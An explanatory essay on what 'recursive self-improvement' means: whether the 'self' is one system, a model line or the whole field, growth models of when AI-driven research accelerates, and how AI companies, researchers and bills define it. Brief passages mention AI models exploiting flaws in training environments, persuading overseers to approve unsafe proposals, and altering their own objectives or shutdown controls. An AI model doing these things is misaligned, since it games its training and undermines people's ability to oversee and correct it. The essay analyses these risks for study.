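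Companies try to keep some improvements to themselves. Willison quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, about "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company get the same result from less compute. With a multiplier of 4, training that used to need 100 units of compute needs only 25. According to the statement, multipliers build on each other and give the company an advantage that is hard to replicate, and Claude will be able to discover them by itself. The company is describing its own prospects, but its claims show how Yudkowsky could still be right.

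Suppose that a company finds a multiplier of 4 every six months and its rivals learn of each one a year later. The company is then always two multipliers ahead, and can do 16 times as much with the same chips. If AI research cuts the interval between discoveries to three months while leaks still take a year, the company will be four multipliers ahead, and the advantage becomes

4⁴ = 256.

The gap in this example has grown because discovery has sped up and leakage hasn't, even though nothing has become more secret. If AI also sped up copying, the gap could stay the same or shrink. So the collective reading might describe the present well but stop being accurate later, if one company's loop became so fast that the rest of the field had little influence on it.

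Yudkowsky also argued that people might not benefit much even if AIs shared every improvement with each other, because biological brains couldn't adopt any of them. Humans would be like a country in which no one can invest, so they can be left behind even when the loop runs through the whole field.

### Does automated research lack what made the idea important?

The main objection to the collective reading is that it applies the term to a process without the original mechanism, in which a system changes itself directly. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* describes a hypothetical model that detects that its working memory is too small for research and enlarges it directly. A present-day model might detect the same problem but be unable to correct it this way, because it has no special insight into its own workings. It would have to prepare data, adjust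 settings and improve training environments, much as human researchers do, and wait for the results.

Lermen argues that recursive self-improvement originally meant a system with self-knowledge and fast feedback, and that Yudkowsky's forecast of an extremely rapid rise depended on both. Automated AI research lacks that self-knowledge, and its feedback is slower. Using the same name for it encourages people to apply Yudkowsky's forecast to it, even though the forecast no longer follows.

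His claim about the original meaning is only partly right, because Good described machines building other machines and Yudkowsky wrote of minds making minds. The better reply is that a loop can strengthen itself without self-knowledge, since a model can help train a successor by experiment, as human researchers do. M1 only has to be better than its predecessor at this kind of research. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved through trial and error, is a small example.

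Lermen's argument about speed is stronger, because each new generation of models has to wait for a training run. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't support the expectation that a line of models will take off within weeks or hours. Lermen also thinks automated research is more likely to go wrong, for instance when a new model learns to exploit flaws in practice environments that a less capable model designed.

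Lermen and the people he criticises disagree more about what the term means than about what will happen. He still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially. He also thinks that AI will probably rewrite itself in the narrow sense eventually, perhaps after automated researchers discover architectures that are easier to understand. In that case, AI systems collectively improving AI would have led to a single system that improves itself.

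### Do copies of one model have enough variety?

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a self-amplifying loop needs "diversity in the input", but today's AI agents are many instances of the same training. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. One of his examples is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents didn't recognise that an approach had failed and didn't start again.

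A remark that Yudkowsky made to Hanson gives a rough way to see how serious this could be. He suggested that adding researchers helps science mainly by raising the quality of the best ideas in each round. Suppose that the quality of an agent's idea follows a bell curve. The best of 10 independent ideas will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 will be about 3.85 above it. But if the agents think alike, so that the quality of any two ideas has a correlation of ρ, the best idea is only

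√(1 − ρ) × 3.85

standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.84 this comes to 1.54, so 10,000 similar agents would do no better than 10 independent ones.

Nobody knows what the correlation is for copies of a real model, and it presumably varies with the task. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much identical language models can gain from working together, even if they start with different instructions. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues already allow for this problem. Their December 2025 definition of a "superhuman AI researcher", quoted by Cunningham, requires enough diversity of expertise to match top researchers with complementary skills.

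The best reply to Salvaggio is that the loop needn't be closed, because M1 can run experiments whose results contain information it did not have. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving with one frozen model because it tested its agents on real programming problems. It also relied on a varied archive, which supports Salvaggio's view that variety matters. Copies that can test their ideas may keep improving, but copies that only talk to each other are likely to stall, like the models that revised their own work without an outside check.

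His objection also applies more strongly to the idea that the "self" is one model copied many times than to the collective reading, because a whole field includes different companies' models and the people who work with them. If a successful loop needs variety, that is a reason to expect it to run through many different systems.

Different companies' models may still be more alike than they look. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, an OpenAI model made nearly all the same mistakes as Anthropic's. The shared methods that help improvements spread may also give systems the same blind spots. Human researchers probably supply much of the variety that the models lack, but they will supply less as AI takes over more of their work.

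## When does the loop speed itself up?

The loop speeds itself up when each improvement increases the ability to do research by more than enough to offset the next improvement being harder to find. This isn't guaranteed under either reading of the "self". A program that rewrites itself may run out of good rewrites, and each model in a company's line may take longer than the last to build a better successor.

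*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the strong case as self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even while outside inputs such as human labour and compute stay fixed. A company that buys twice as many chips and then progresses faster doesn't qualify, because the extra speed came from the chips.

### A workforce that adds to itself

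Many recent attempts to find out when this would happen start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how forecasters adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research work they do with a given amount of compute, and let L be the labour that goes into improving them. Then

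rate of change of A = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, because some try the same things and all have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A slows the same researchers' percentage gains to about 76% of their previous rate.

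With a fixed human staff, the percentage rate of progress keeps falling. In Jones's account, technology has still grown steadily because the number of researchers has kept growing.

AI systems could provide that growth themselves. Suppose the hypothetical company has enough chips to run 10,000 instances of M1. If M2 does the same work with half the compute, the same chips can run 20,000 instances of M2. If AI does all the research, labour is compute multiplied by efficiency:

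L = C · A,

where C is the compute available for research. Putting this into the first equation gives

rate of change of A = δ · C^λ · A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β.

When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies research output by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides the rate of percentage progress by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is larger than 1. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

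More compute speeds up progress but doesn't change which of the three cases applies. If λ is 0.7, a company with twice the chips goes through the same doublings about 1.6 times as fast.

### Two examples with different results

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table compares two invented cases that differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find. In both, the first doubling takes a year.

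| | λ = 0.7, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.7, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 times | 1.15 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 7.9 months | 15.8 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 4.7 years | 20 years |

In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 64 months. On a graph, A rises towards a vertical asymptote. In the second case, AI still improves AI and the workforce grows with every step, but progress slows down.

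The second loop still makes progress much faster than a fixed workforce would. If the workforce stayed at its original size and the first doubling also took a year, each doubling with β at 0.9 would take almost 1.9 times as long as the last, and ten doublings would take nearly 600 years instead of 20.

The real values are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. But those industries don't produce their own researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from evidence on AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about diminishing returns, but warns that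 this conclusion depends on limited data and simplified models.

### Solomonoff's community of researchers

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described a growing artificial workforce decades earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a "computer science community" of size c, which starts at 1 and comes to include machines as well as people. Each year people spend a fixed sum, R, on new machines. If x is the computing power that a dollar buys, the community grows at the rate

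dc/dt = R · x.

A larger community also makes computing cheaper more quickly:

d(ln x)/dt = a · c,

where a is a constant. Solomonoff chose it so that a community of the original size would double x every four years. Cheaper computing then adds more machines to the community, and the larger community makes computing cheaper still.

In these equations, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive level of spending. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought the community could easily grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

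In this model, a community improves, and no machine in it has to change itself. Solomonoff did list a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as a milestone, but he placed it before the runaway growth. That growth begins after people have built about ten thousand copies of a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability. This is very close to the collective reading, except that Solomonoff also counted the human scientists.

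The model gives more optimistic results than Jones's because it has no diminishing returns. In the model, a community of a given size always improves computing at the same percentage rate, however advanced computing already is. But Ord points out that keeping up the past rate of improvement in computing has taken increasing amounts of labour and money.

Solomonoff's c also counts a machine with the capacity of ten scientists as ten separate scientists. He doubted this in an afterthought, writing that it was better to have two experts "in the same head than two in the same room". People communicate through speech, which carries little of what they know, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science.

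In Jones's terms, this would put λ above 1, although Jones assumed it was at most 1. In the example with β at 0.9, raising λ from 0.7 to 1.1 raises r from 0.8 to 1.2, so the loop would accelerate. If Solomonoff was right, a workforce that thinks as one mind could pass the threshold even if an equally large group of separate systems would not. No one has measured λ for either arrangement, and a single mind may lack the variety that helps a group find new ideas.

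### More labour is not more intelligence

Ord's first correction to the standard model is that a rise in A, which measures efficiency, gives the company more AI researchers or faster ones, but not more intelligent ones. He therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". A thousandfold increase would turn 10,000 AI researchers into the equivalent of 10 million with the same ability.

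Ord thinks the model may be useful as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more effective. But the model doesn't cover the intelligence explosion that Good wrote about. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) partly fills this gap by modelling efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency has the same effect as adding more automated researchers, while greater capability widens the range of research tasks they can do.

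Forecasters have a good reason to model efficiency, because they can measure it. A system that does the same work with half the compute is twice as efficient, but "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Ord illustrates this with chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the same improvement means exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress in intelligence counts as accelerating can therefore depend on the scale.

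More labour may also help with some kinds of work more than others. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make current systems good at tasks whose results a program can't check. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop only needs the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

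### Why the length of a generation matters

The standard model also leaves out delays. In a differential equation, any gain in A speeds up research immediately, but in the hypothetical company, M2's greater efficiency can't speed up research until M2 has finished training.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per generation time. If every gain takes effect immediately, A reaches infinity after exactly one generation time. If the gains arrive only at the end of each generation, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. A soon becomes enormous, but it stays finite over any finite period if each generation takes, say, six months, because only finitely many generations fit into that period.

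Ord proves that growth in steps reaches a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. But if the nth generation takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2 and so on), the total time grows without limit. There is then no vertical asymptote, however large the gains are, even though the generation time approaches zero.

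A process can grow faster than any exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date. In Jones-style models that use the power r, the two always occur together. Ord argues that once one allows for generation time, faster-than-exponential growth normally has no such asymptote.

For successors that need long training runs, the first condition looks very hard to meet. Eth and Davidson discuss the months it takes to train a model from scratch as a possible bottleneck and find that there may be ways around it. One is for each model to make the next training run faster, but Ord expects training runs to reach a minimum length eventually. From then on, if every generation improved efficiency by the same percentage, growth would be exponential, which could still be very fast. A line of models that doubled its efficiency every six months would improve fourfold in a year, and one that doubled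 it every month would improve about 4,000-fold.

A program that edits itself has a much shorter generation time, perhaps only seconds if it rewrites its scaffold. This brings it closer to the first condition but not necessarily to the second. Ord thinks rewriting the scaffold around a fixed model would soon stop producing gains, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The experiments with frozen models, described earlier, tend to support him. Generation time also includes testing, so if a program needs an hour of tests to find out whether an edit helped, its generation time can't fall much below an hour until it finds a faster test.

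Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It would then speed up as AI took over more of the work and shortened the generation time. Once that time reached its minimum, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, until AI approached some limit and leveled off.

During the second phase, it would be hard to tell what comes next. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is clearly accelerating, but it would never produce an asymptote if the pattern continued. According to Ord, measurements over a limited period can't show what comes next without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, because gains at one stage can make up for weakness at another. He suggests also tracking how fast, and how far, generation times can fall.

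### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for acceleration in terms of an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The loop is self-sustaining if a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms makes people and AI systems find further improvements more than 1% faster, with outside inputs fixed. In the growth model above, this elasticity is r.

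The effect of greater efficiency has two parts. It directly makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with the research. As an invented example, suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency has a direct effect of 0.1% and raises capability by 2%, and that each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. The total is

0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.1,

which is just enough. If a shortage of chips halved the last effect to 0.25%, the total would fall to 0.6 and the loop would fade.

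To compare this condition with real data, they rearranged it into a product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

- The return to research is how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. They estimated that both had tripled each year, which makes this quantity 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 if one measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. This means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
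- The response of research effort to capability is almost unknown, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

One extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham's team concludes that the loop is probably not self-sustaining now but seems to be getting stronger.

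The 9% probably overestimates what AI did over that period. It relies on employees' reports of their own productivity, and labour is only one part of research, so a fourfold gain in people's output would raise total research effort by less than fourfold. The numbers also match only loosely, because the fourfold gain came from a survey about Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

But an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise above the threshold, which requires research effort to double for every 4.5 points. If the first eight points had made staff only 10% more productive, the last eight would have had to add more than 15% each to reach a fourfold gain. Anthropic's informal polls from October suggest that self-reported productivity doubled within a few months, but METR gave them very little weight.

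The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, from about 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training large models to tenfold for the whole process. If nothing else in the calculation changed, the lower figure would raise the threshold to about 18% a point. The higher figure would lower it to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would then be enough. The calculation shows which measurements matter most, but it is weak evidence about whether AI companies have reached the threshold.

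*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly finds that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

### What could weaken it

The elasticities may also change as AI improves. AI research combines several inputs, and when one becomes abundant, the scarce ones limit progress. The inputs Cunningham and colleagues discuss are human labour, data, and compute for training models, running them and carrying out experiments.

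Compute for experiments may be the most serious limit. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest went into experiments. If each experiment needs more compute as models grow, a larger AI workforce will have more ideas than it can test. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't cause an explosion if the compute for experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether it has to grow that fast.

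Some improvements in algorithms may also work only at large scale. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them, so capability would eventually stop rising if compute were fixed. But researchers may have found large-scale improvements because they kept getting more compute and looked for ways to use it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers or AI systems might look for improvements that work at a smaller scale.

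Another possibility is that AI quickly finds the easy improvements and then gets stuck. METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents made cheap progress at first, but it roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while money spent on human labour kept producing gains for longer. Their results came from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

Uneven progress could also produce only a temporary acceleration. If AI can improve only one of two training processes that use equal amounts of compute, it can at most halve the total compute needed, by the same logic as Amdahl's law. For the gains to continue, it would have to start improving the other process.

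Companies can relieve some of these shortages with money. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for chips and data, and these make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the effect of AI research. If the research loop contributes 0.6 and two economic loops contribute 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 1.1, although no single loop would be enough alone. This acceleration involves customers, investors and chip makers as well as AI systems, and probably happens more slowly. It is also easier to interrupt. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

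### The reproduction number

Burtsev reaches a closely related condition by a different route. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = χa / σ.

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of further research, χ (chi) is the operational closure described earlier, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. If an improvement could make research 30% more productive, but only half of that gain survives and further progress becomes 10% harder, then χa/σ is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.5. The effects of an improvement grow from cycle to cycle when this ratio is above 1 and fade when it is below 1, as with k in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

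In the growth model, Burtsev's number is λ/β. It is 1.75 in the accelerating example and about 0.78 in the other, so both tests agree.

The difference between fast progress and self-amplifying progress is especially clear in Burtsev's version. More researchers or chips can speed up development without changing the reproduction number, and a loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed therefore doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. To tell, one would need to know whether each improvement makes the next one easier over several cycles.

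The length of a cycle again limits the speed. In Burtsev's model, each cycle can multiply the lead from an extra improvement by at most the reproduction number, however many resources a company adds. If that number is 1.75, the lead could grow about threefold a year with six-month cycles and about 800-fold with one-month cycles. As with Ord's generation time, a program that edits itself could improve much faster than a line of separately trained successors, if its edits kept working.

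A loop can also rise above 1 and later fall below it. Burtsev expects progress within any one approach to AI to get harder as researchers use up its possibilities, until the difficulty outweighs the gains. A new architecture could then start another period of amplification.

A loop can matter without passing the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the loop stays below 1, and a chosen level of capability arrives in about 21 years instead of 24. In another, the loop exceeds 1 only modestly and for a limited time, and that level arrives in about 13 years. He chose the inputs to illustrate the model, not to make forecasts. In a simpler example from Ord, if AI made research ten times as fast but never sped it up further, there would be no explosion, but a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

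## How do AI companies, researchers and policy bodies define the term now?

Most current definitions count an AI system building a better successor as recursive self-improvement. They differ more over how much of the work people may still do and whether progress has to speed up. Some leading AI companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that does this fully autonomously, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Individual companies also use the term inconsistently.

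### Anthropic's two senses

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic defined the term as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They added that "we are not there yet", as Cunningham records. Under this definition people do none of the design work, but the system can work at any speed, so one that took ten years to build its successor would qualify if nobody helped it.

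Clark, one of the company's founders, distinguished two versions of the idea in his newsletter the same month. The "maximalist" version is essentially the definition above. The "prosaic" version is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves", in which the whole laboratory improves and people can still do much of the work.

The distinction helps to reconcile what people at Anthropic have said about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In January 2026 Jan Leike, a safety researcher there, announced that the process "has begun", according to Common Dreams' *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. People at the company said in June that it had not arrived. In September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was already starting across the industry, as @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* reports in Japanese. All three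 statements can be true if Leike and Amodei meant the prosaic version and the June definition referred to the maximalist one.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold based on speed, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold while recursive self-improvement, as the company defined it in June, is still some way off.

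On 30 November Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which again assumes that people can take part in the process. One possible rule would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations of models a year.

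### OpenAI's threshold and its wider usage

OpenAI's most exact definition is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide which capabilities need extra safeguards. The framework defines the category "AI Self-improvement" as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

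The upper threshold, Critical, is for a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI gives two tests, and passing either is enough:

- The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The model causes an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, and the company can keep up that pace for several months.

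OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies a 2024 pace of about 20 weeks. If a model reaches Critical, the company is to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

Neither test quite matches the words "fully automated". AI might make progress five times as fast while people still chose the research questions. A superhuman research agent might exist without that speedup if the company had too few chips to run the agent's experiments. The second test also doesn't require continuing acceleration, since a company that jumped to five times the 2024 pace and stayed there would pass. Using both tests makes some sense for a tripwire, because together they catch more than one dangerous situation, but the resulting definition mixes automation with speed.

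The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for "superhuman". It also points out that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator, and argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold. The fivefold test is much less vague, but OpenAI could apply it only after months of very fast progress.

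The April 2025 version of the framework seems to be the latest. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the company's Astra model.

OpenAI uses the term more broadly elsewhere. In a September 2026 proposal for international standards, it described AI systems doing more of the work of developing later generations, which could speed up progress, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing, "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". The words "fully autonomous" would be redundant if recursive self-improvement already meant full automation,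 as it does in the framework.

### Researchers and policy groups

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the widest definition from a large company's researchers. They treat the "self" as only a matter of structure and hold that weak loops may already exist. Ord's analysis of growth is similarly inclusive, covering both newly trained successors and rewritten scaffolds.

Conitzer's definition doesn't specify how much help the AI may have, and he notes that it already seems to apply if people may still do some of the steps. Even human approval of every step might mean little. People who no longer understood the AI's proposals could approve them because it argued that they were safe, much as a judge may hesitate to release a defendant whom a computer has labelled high-risk. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks anyone who claims that AI is improving itself autonomously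 to specify where people are involved and how much they do.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group, gives a definition of recursive self-improvement close to the single-system reading, but it also says the process is "emerging in tangible ways" at companies whose AI systems automate parts of their own development. Those systems mostly help to build other models, so this example fits the collective reading better than the group's definition does.

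*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is a firmer case. It builds on the introspection threshold described earlier and treats self-reference as the basis of recursive self-improvement, so a system has to be able to work on itself.

Researchers may agree about what these terms mean more than the documents suggest. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that they used terms such as "takeoff" and "recursive improvement" in fairly similar ways. However, the interviewers had supplied some of the key definitions, and only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited took part. The study also shows how easily a term's meaning can broaden. Eth and Davidson's acronym for AI that automates AI research, ASARA, originally meant systems able to replace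 any remote research worker at a leading company. In the interviews it meant systems that "meaningfully contribute", which a good coding assistant already does.

Some writers use a scale instead of a single boundary. On 10 September 2026, researchers in China posted a paper about "the last AI built by humans" that describes five levels of self-improvement. The paper had not been peer reviewed. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead the work at the lower levels, while at higher levels the system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides what to do about them. Eventually it improves its own method of self-improvement. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by people, because responsibility passes to AI gradually on this scale.

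### Laws and bills

No law appears to define recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill that would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relies on a summary of the planned bill and reports no definition of the term. The ban would also cover models that change their own objectives or shutdown controls without permission, which is close to reading "self" as a single system.

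Another American bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, fits the collective reading. It would require a federal centre to track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models", in the words of Rep. Whitesides's office.

Members of Congress introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same September. The House version uses a compute threshold instead, and would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The threshold applies to a training run whether people or AI designed it, so Congress could pass the rule without deciding what the "self" is. But the rule would miss a system that improved its scaffold without further training.

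### Is the collective reading the usual one?

The table compares the definitions, including one from a legal commentary, National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. That definition requires AI to build successive generations autonomously and "at ever faster speeds".

| Definition | What the "self" is | How much human work may remain | Must progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 (also Clark's "maximalist" version) | A system and the successor it develops | None | No |
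| Clark's "prosaic" version | The AI laboratories | No limit given | Yes, with compounding gains |
| OpenAI, framework of 2025 | A model and the next generation it brings about | None by the definition, some by one of its tests | Only one test requires a speedup, to a fixed level |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Successive generations of AI | Varying amounts | No, though it may |
| Genewein and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Any AI process that feeds back into itself | Some | AI has to speed up research, by no stated amount |
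| Conitzer | A line of AI systems | Left open | No |
| Burtsev | A whole research and development system | Any amount | No, the loop may be weak |
| Institute for Security and Technology | One system | Not stated | Gains have to compound |
| *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* | One system that can refer to itself | Not stated | Its capacity to improve has to grow |
| National Law Review | Successive generations of AI | None | Yes |
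| Five-level scale | A model and its successors | Most at the bottom, very little at the top | No |

Under nine of the eleven definitions in the table, building a successor counts as recursive self-improvement, so in that sense the collective reading is the usual one here. The table gives weaker support to the broader claim that the "self" is AI in general, whoever owns it. Anthropic's phrase "its own successor" suggests a line of models, and most of the other definitions leave unclear whether improvements that pass between companies count.

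The table is a sample, and its rows are not independent, since Clark helped write Anthropic's definition and OpenAI appears twice. It also leans towards recent documents about the leading companies, which normally improve AI by building successors. A sample of papers about self-improving agents would probably contain more definitions in which one program changes itself.

The other two columns show much less agreement. The National Law Review article requires both full autonomy and rising speed, but it also reports that recursive self-improvement has begun to emerge across the industry. By that definition, AI would already be building its successors without people.

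### Would any technology count?

*Iron Makes Iron* objects that if recursive self-improvement can include people doing much of the work and needn't accelerate progress, little seems to separate AI from other technologies. Metalworkers used iron tools to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railways. The essay calls this pattern "weak recursion" and finds it normal in the history of technology. "Strong recursion", where a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, has never happened as far as anyone knows.

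On this view, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, because the measured progress was on well-specified tasks and people probably did most of the specifying. The essay adds that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but that companies have also greatly increased the compute they use to run finished models, and those models do much of the research work.

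Restricting the definition to AI excludes iron and railways, but it doesn't explain why AI that helps make AI should matter more than iron that helps make iron.

Yudkowsky had tried to explain this in a December 2008 post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. A commenter had argued that progress in chips was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. Yudkowsky replied by asking how much the pace of chip development would change if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to work with computers from 1998. He also asked how much it would change if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines without learning how they were made.

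He guessed that it would hardly change. If computing power normally doubled every 18 months, doubling might now take 17 or 19 months. The engineers used computers, but computing power did not limit their work, so the feedback was weak.

He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. When the chips become twice as fast, so do the engineers, and work that used to take 18 months takes nine. If they move to new chips at each doubling, the doublings take

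18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

in total, however many there are. If they move to faster chips continuously, the whole series takes about 26 months. Writing y for the time the engineers have experienced and t for calendar time, in suitable units, the continuous version is

dy/dt = eʸ, so y = −ln(C − t),

where C is the date at which y becomes infinite. Physical limits would intervene before then. But the same test now gives a completely different answer. Engineers who received chips from six doublings ahead would work 2⁶, or 64, times as fast.

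Yudkowsky didn't think this would happen, and he found it a dull version of the future because the engineers get faster but not smarter. He used it to show that "running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers".

### How far the reply works

The first half of the experiment rests on a guess about Intel, where Yudkowsky had never worked. A commenter objected, without figures, that modern chips were too complicated to design without recent computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky, who had no figures either, answered that Intel could link many old computers together at a bearable cost, though he was less sure about simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods.

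The test is more useful than Yudkowsky's answer to it because it measures how much the pace of research depends on the current version of a company's product, not just whether researchers use the product. It can be applied roughly to Anthropic. METR's very uncertain estimate implies that without the newer models' help, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice that pace, so progress that now takes 18 months would take 30. Yudkowsky expected a difference of about one month at Intel.

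AI also differs from iron because it can take over the researchers' work, while a railway can carry rails but can't do the engineer's job. When instances of M1 do research on M2, some of the researchers are products of earlier research, as in the second half of the thought experiment. As AI takes over more of the work, the company becomes less like the Intel that uses computers and more like the Intel that runs on them.

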